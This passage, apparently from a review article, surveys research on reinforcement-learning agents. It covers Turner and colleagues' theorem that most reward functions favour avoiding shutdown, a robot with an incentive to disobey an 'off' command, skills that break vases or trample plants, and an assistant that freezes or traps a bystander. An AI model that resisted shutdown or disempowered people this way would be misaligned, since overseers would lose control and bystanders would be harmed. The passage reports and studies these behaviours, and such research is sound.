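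$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best expected return from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state, which the agent can no longer change. If each of the robot's six possible states has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, its power is 6/7 in the hall, because it can move to whichever state has the highest reward. Its power is 1/2 when it is off.

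Turner and colleagues work out what "most" reward functions favour by assigning the same set of rewards to the states in every possible way. Six different rewards can be assigned to the robot's six states in 720 ways. Pressing the switch is best in the 120 cases where being off has the highest reward, and in the other 600 the robot should avoid it. Their main theorem extends this argument to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, in worlds where one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another with the states renamed. Most reward functions favour staying on because being off is a single outcome, while staying on usually leaves several open.

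The theorem counts reward functions but doesn't estimate how likely people are to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The proof also assumes a finite world and an optimal policy, but trained agents are rarely optimal in complex environments. An agent can also keep its own options open without reducing anyone else's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't formally describe when this would happen.

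### What if the agent trains on every goal?

The theorem also covers goals that consist of a single state. For example, a reward function can give 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere, and moving the 1 from state to state produces the set of goals that a goal-reaching agent practises. Five of the robot's six goals require it to stay on and the sixth requires it to switch itself off, so a perfect goal-reaching robot avoids the switch under most commands but presses it when told to.

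When all goals are equally likely, power equals the best possible average score on persistent goals, which is 1 in the hall and 1/6 when the robot is off. But each run rewards the robot only for reaching the current goal, not for having power.

This changes if the goal can change during a run and the robot's return includes later goals. Suppose a run has five goals, the first is "off", and the other four are random. Ignoring travel time, a robot that obeys the first command reaches an average of 1 + 4 × 1/6 ≈ 1.67 goals, while one that never presses the switch reaches an average of 4 × 5/6 ≈ 3.33. The robot therefore has an incentive to disobey. The usual goal-reaching objectives avoid this problem by computing the return as if the current goal will never change, but a robot that practises continuously without resets could face it.

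Mutual information skill learning doesn't discourage the agent from switching itself off either. With six codes, the agent would learn to press the switch for one of them, since an observer can easily recognise the result. A coverage objective does give the agent a reason to stay on if being off ends its exploration, much as curious agents in video games learned to avoid dying.

A command can direct an agent trained on outcomes, but it rarely specifies everything the user cares about. The goal-reaching robot switches itself off on request, which supports the argument that outcome-driven training supplies only ability and a later command determines the aim. But the robot that went through the mud to reach the prize did what its command required and still did the wrong thing.

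The agent may also pursue something other than the commanded goal. When Bastankhah and colleagues moved their single-goal agent closer to its goal at several points during training, it headed for the nearest region whose vectors resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. In that case, the command alone was not enough to predict where the agent would go.

The reply also ignores what happens before anybody gives a command, because practice has consequences of its own.

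### Side effects of practice

An agent that must reach every feasible state has to practise reaching the ones in which something is broken. Suppose the robot can end a run in any of the four rooms, with a vase either intact or broken. That makes eight outcomes instead of four, so the maximum mutual information rises from 2 bits to 3. To reach 3 bits, the robot has to break the vase in half its runs. In a real house, unlike in a simulator, the vase can't be restored after each run.

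Learning offline from recordings avoids new damage, but the robot can still learn from them how to knock over a cup, and someone may later give it a command for which that skill is useful.

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, try to teach skills that change one thing and leave the rest alone. They describe the state as a list of variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has picked up each tool. Each skill has a set V of target variables, and its side effects are the expected number of other variables that differ between the start and the end:

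$$\sum_{s_T}\Pr(s_T\mid s_0)\sum_{j\notin V}\mathbf{1}\{s_T^j\neq s_0^j\}$$

Here $s_0$ is the first state, $s_T$ is the last, and j runs over the variables outside V. If a skill fetches a tool and returns to its starting point but knocks over a cup half the time, its side effects equal 0.5. The agent earns an ordinary skill-learning reward for its target variables, minus a penalty for changes to the others.

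An earlier method, DUSDi, tried to do this with mutual information alone, by making each part of the skill code uninformative about the variables that part isn't supposed to control. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that a robot arm could satisfy this condition and still spill a cup of coffee. If it knocked the cup over whatever the code, the spill would carry no information about the code.

They tested their penalty in three small grid worlds with 16 skills each. One had four tools to collect, another had resources near fragile plants, and the third had a treasure that the agent could reach only by getting muddy. In the world with tools, focusing the skills also improved exploration. A score for how many states the agent could reach by combining skills rose by a factor of 5.3 for VIC, 2.7 for DIAYN and 3 for LSD.

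The most relevant test used incomplete rewards. In the world with plants, the agent earned 1 for collecting the resources and reaching a corner, whether or not it trampled any plants. Agents that chose among ordinary or DUSDi skills earned this reward but trampled plants, while agents with focused skills earned it and avoided the plants. When the penalty was set to zero in the muddy world, agents failed the full task, which included a limit on how much mud they could spread.

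These results suggest that a user can give a less detailed command if the agent has already learned careful skills. However, a person had to supply a separate variable for each plant, and a robot with a camera has no such variables. The measure also compares the state at the end of a skill with the state at its beginning, not with what would have happened without the agent, so if somebody else closes a door while the robot is working, that counts as a side effect. The agent still has to trample plants during training to learn that this reduces its reward.

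People can prevent some of this damage by giving a dangerous room the opposite of the goal's vector, as Bastankhah and colleagues did. Their agent stayed out of the room during and after training, and found other routes to the goal. They describe these experiments as preliminary. Somebody must know in advance which states are dangerous, and the agent can still enter them because a low similarity score only discourages it.

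### Letting people choose which outcomes matter

Two methods from 2026 let people supply the definition of "meaningful" control that Levine left open, by labelling short pieces of the agent's behaviour.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, adapt METRA's reward, which pays the agent for moving in the direction of its code on a learned map φ. A person labels segments of behaviour as bad, neutral or good, and every state in a segment receives the same label. For any state s, COLLIE finds the distance on the map to the nearest bad, neutral and good example, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. It combines them into a weight:

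$$w(s)=\frac{e^{-d_1}+2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0}+e^{-d_1}+e^{-d_2}}$$

The new reward is METRA's reward multiplied by the weight w(s). If the distances to bad, neutral and good examples are 1, 3 and 5, the weight is about 0.15. If they are 5, 3 and 1, it is about 1.85, so the reward for the same step is about 12 times as large. The method relies on METRA's map, which places states a few steps apart close together. Consecutive states tend to be similarly desirable, so a few labels can influence the reward for many unlabelled states. To cover a wider range of behaviour, COLLIE selects the segments that differ most from those already labelled for people to label next.

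Luan and colleagues mostly used 40 labelled segments of 20 states each, and 100 labels for tasks with camera images. The score below is the number of safe squares or stretches of track the skills reached, minus the number of unsafe ones. The last column uses a hand-designed weight instead of labels. All results are averages over five runs.

| Task | METRA | COLLIE | Hand-designed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
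| Ant: go north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant: stay within a range | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant: avoid hazardous areas | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Half-cheetah: go right | −8 | 102 | 98 |
| Humanoid: avoid hazardous areas, from images | 22 | 81 | 75 |

COLLIE made a large difference when much of the floor was off limits, but no difference when the ant only had to avoid certain hazardous areas, where METRA already scored well. With ten labels instead of 40, the score for going north fell to 801, and results varied much more between runs.

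A set of skills can score well for coverage and still include unsafe ones. In a later test, which penalised the ant for entering forbidden areas, COLLIE's skills scored −913 on average on the range task. DIAYN's skills, which barely moved the ant, scored 210. Even the skills from the hand-designed weight scored −596. Part of the reason may be that the weight is never negative. The agent gets little reward for moving through a bad area but no penalty, so crossing it can be worthwhile if there is a good area beyond it. COLLIE also begins with unguided exploration, and a person can label a dangerous segment only after the agent has produced it.

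In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask people to label each segment of behaviour as irrelevant or as a category such as running or jumping, instead of judging how good it is. A network learns to predict these labels, and part of the skill code specifies a category. The agent gets more reward when the network classifies its behaviour as that category. It also gets rewards for diversity and exploration, as in CIC, so that it learns several ways of running.

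An alternative is to ask people which of two behaviours they prefer. Hussonnois and colleagues prove that, in their model of such questions, the chance that a comparison is informative about a relevant category is inversely proportional to the number of categories, while the chance for a label doesn't depend on that number. In a simple navigation test with 2 to 16 categories, comparisons worked less well than labels when there were many categories.

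The choice of segments to label also matters. With random selection, only 2% of the hopper's labels and 15% of the four-legged robot's fell into a relevant category. The method used the network's own predictions to select a more balanced set, which raised this share above 50% for every simulated body.

In the main tests, agents trained for 2 million steps with 1,400 labels, then fine-tuned their skills on 12 tasks. The method generally outperformed unguided skill learning. Even with 40 labels, its skills did better before fine-tuning than those of ComSD, an unguided method. But the relevant categories were the test tasks, and a program generated the labels from those tasks' rewards. The tests therefore show that labels can direct skill learning towards known tasks, but they provide little evidence about tasks that weren't known in advance.

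Both methods mainly used simulated labels. For COLLIE, a program generated the labels from fixed rules, and performance remained fairly good when Luan and colleagues added errors near the boundaries of unsafe areas. Hussonnois and colleagues also spent about 20 minutes labelling 400 segments themselves in a navigation task with four categories. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, though the resulting skills looked similar. This is encouraging, but the labellers knew the task well and looked at still pictures of a path. Judging whether a humanoid's movement could injure someone would be harder.

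These methods bring back some of the supervision that Levine wanted to remove. People have to supply state variables, identify dangerous areas or label behaviour. This may be much less work than writing a reward for every task, because the same labels can shape a set of skills. But the labels cover only behaviour the agent has shown so far, and new surroundings may require new labels.

### Rewarding a person's control

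Another option is to reward the agent for increasing a person's control instead of its own. In *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment, 2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues add a measure of human empowerment to an assistant's reward. The assistant can then help without knowing the person's goal, for example by opening a door that gives the person access to more rooms. Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation, so they also propose a substitute that takes less. They report the first successful use of the idea to assist real people, though their assistant did not outperform one that knew the goal.

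*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines a related quantity, *effective empowerment*, as the mutual information between a person's current action and future states while the assistant is also acting. The assistant maximises this over time, so it can earn reward now for helping the person reach a state where they will have more control later.

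Ordinary empowerment measures how much influence a person could have if they chose their actions to maximise it. Effective empowerment measures the influence of the actions they actually take, which makes it easier to estimate, but it can miss freedom that the person doesn't use. If someone always goes to room A, their actions carry no information about where they will end up, and their effective empowerment is zero. An assistant rewarded for increasing effective empowerment would gain nothing by keeping the door to room B open, even though the person might need it one day.

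Helping one person can also reduce another's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that helps a user while a bystander pursues separate goals nearby. They measured the bystander's effective empowerment three steps ahead and compared its discounted sum over the run with the sum when the assistant acts at random. They call the bystander *disempowered* if the sum is lower than under the random assistant.

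The experiments used 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, while another inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The table shows how often each reduced the bystander's empowerment, with 100 layouts per row:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
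| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant did this by standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because removing the box would not have helped the user.

The ability to freeze the bystander made the largest difference. The goal-inferring assistant used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. When the empowerment-maximising assistant estimated the user's future options, it assumed the bystander would move at random, which may have reduced its incentive to intervene. If so, its better result depends on how the designers modelled the bystander.

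The rates are also hard to interpret on their own. Any reduction counts under the definition, however small, so noise could contribute to rates near 50%, though it could not explain 96%. The comparison is with a random assistant, whose box movements sometimes open a path for the bystander, so an assistant that did nothing might be a more natural baseline.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where maximising the user's empowerment alone had reduced the bystander's. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowded place. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal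 weight, but they point out that there is no correct answer to the question of whom the assistant should prioritise.
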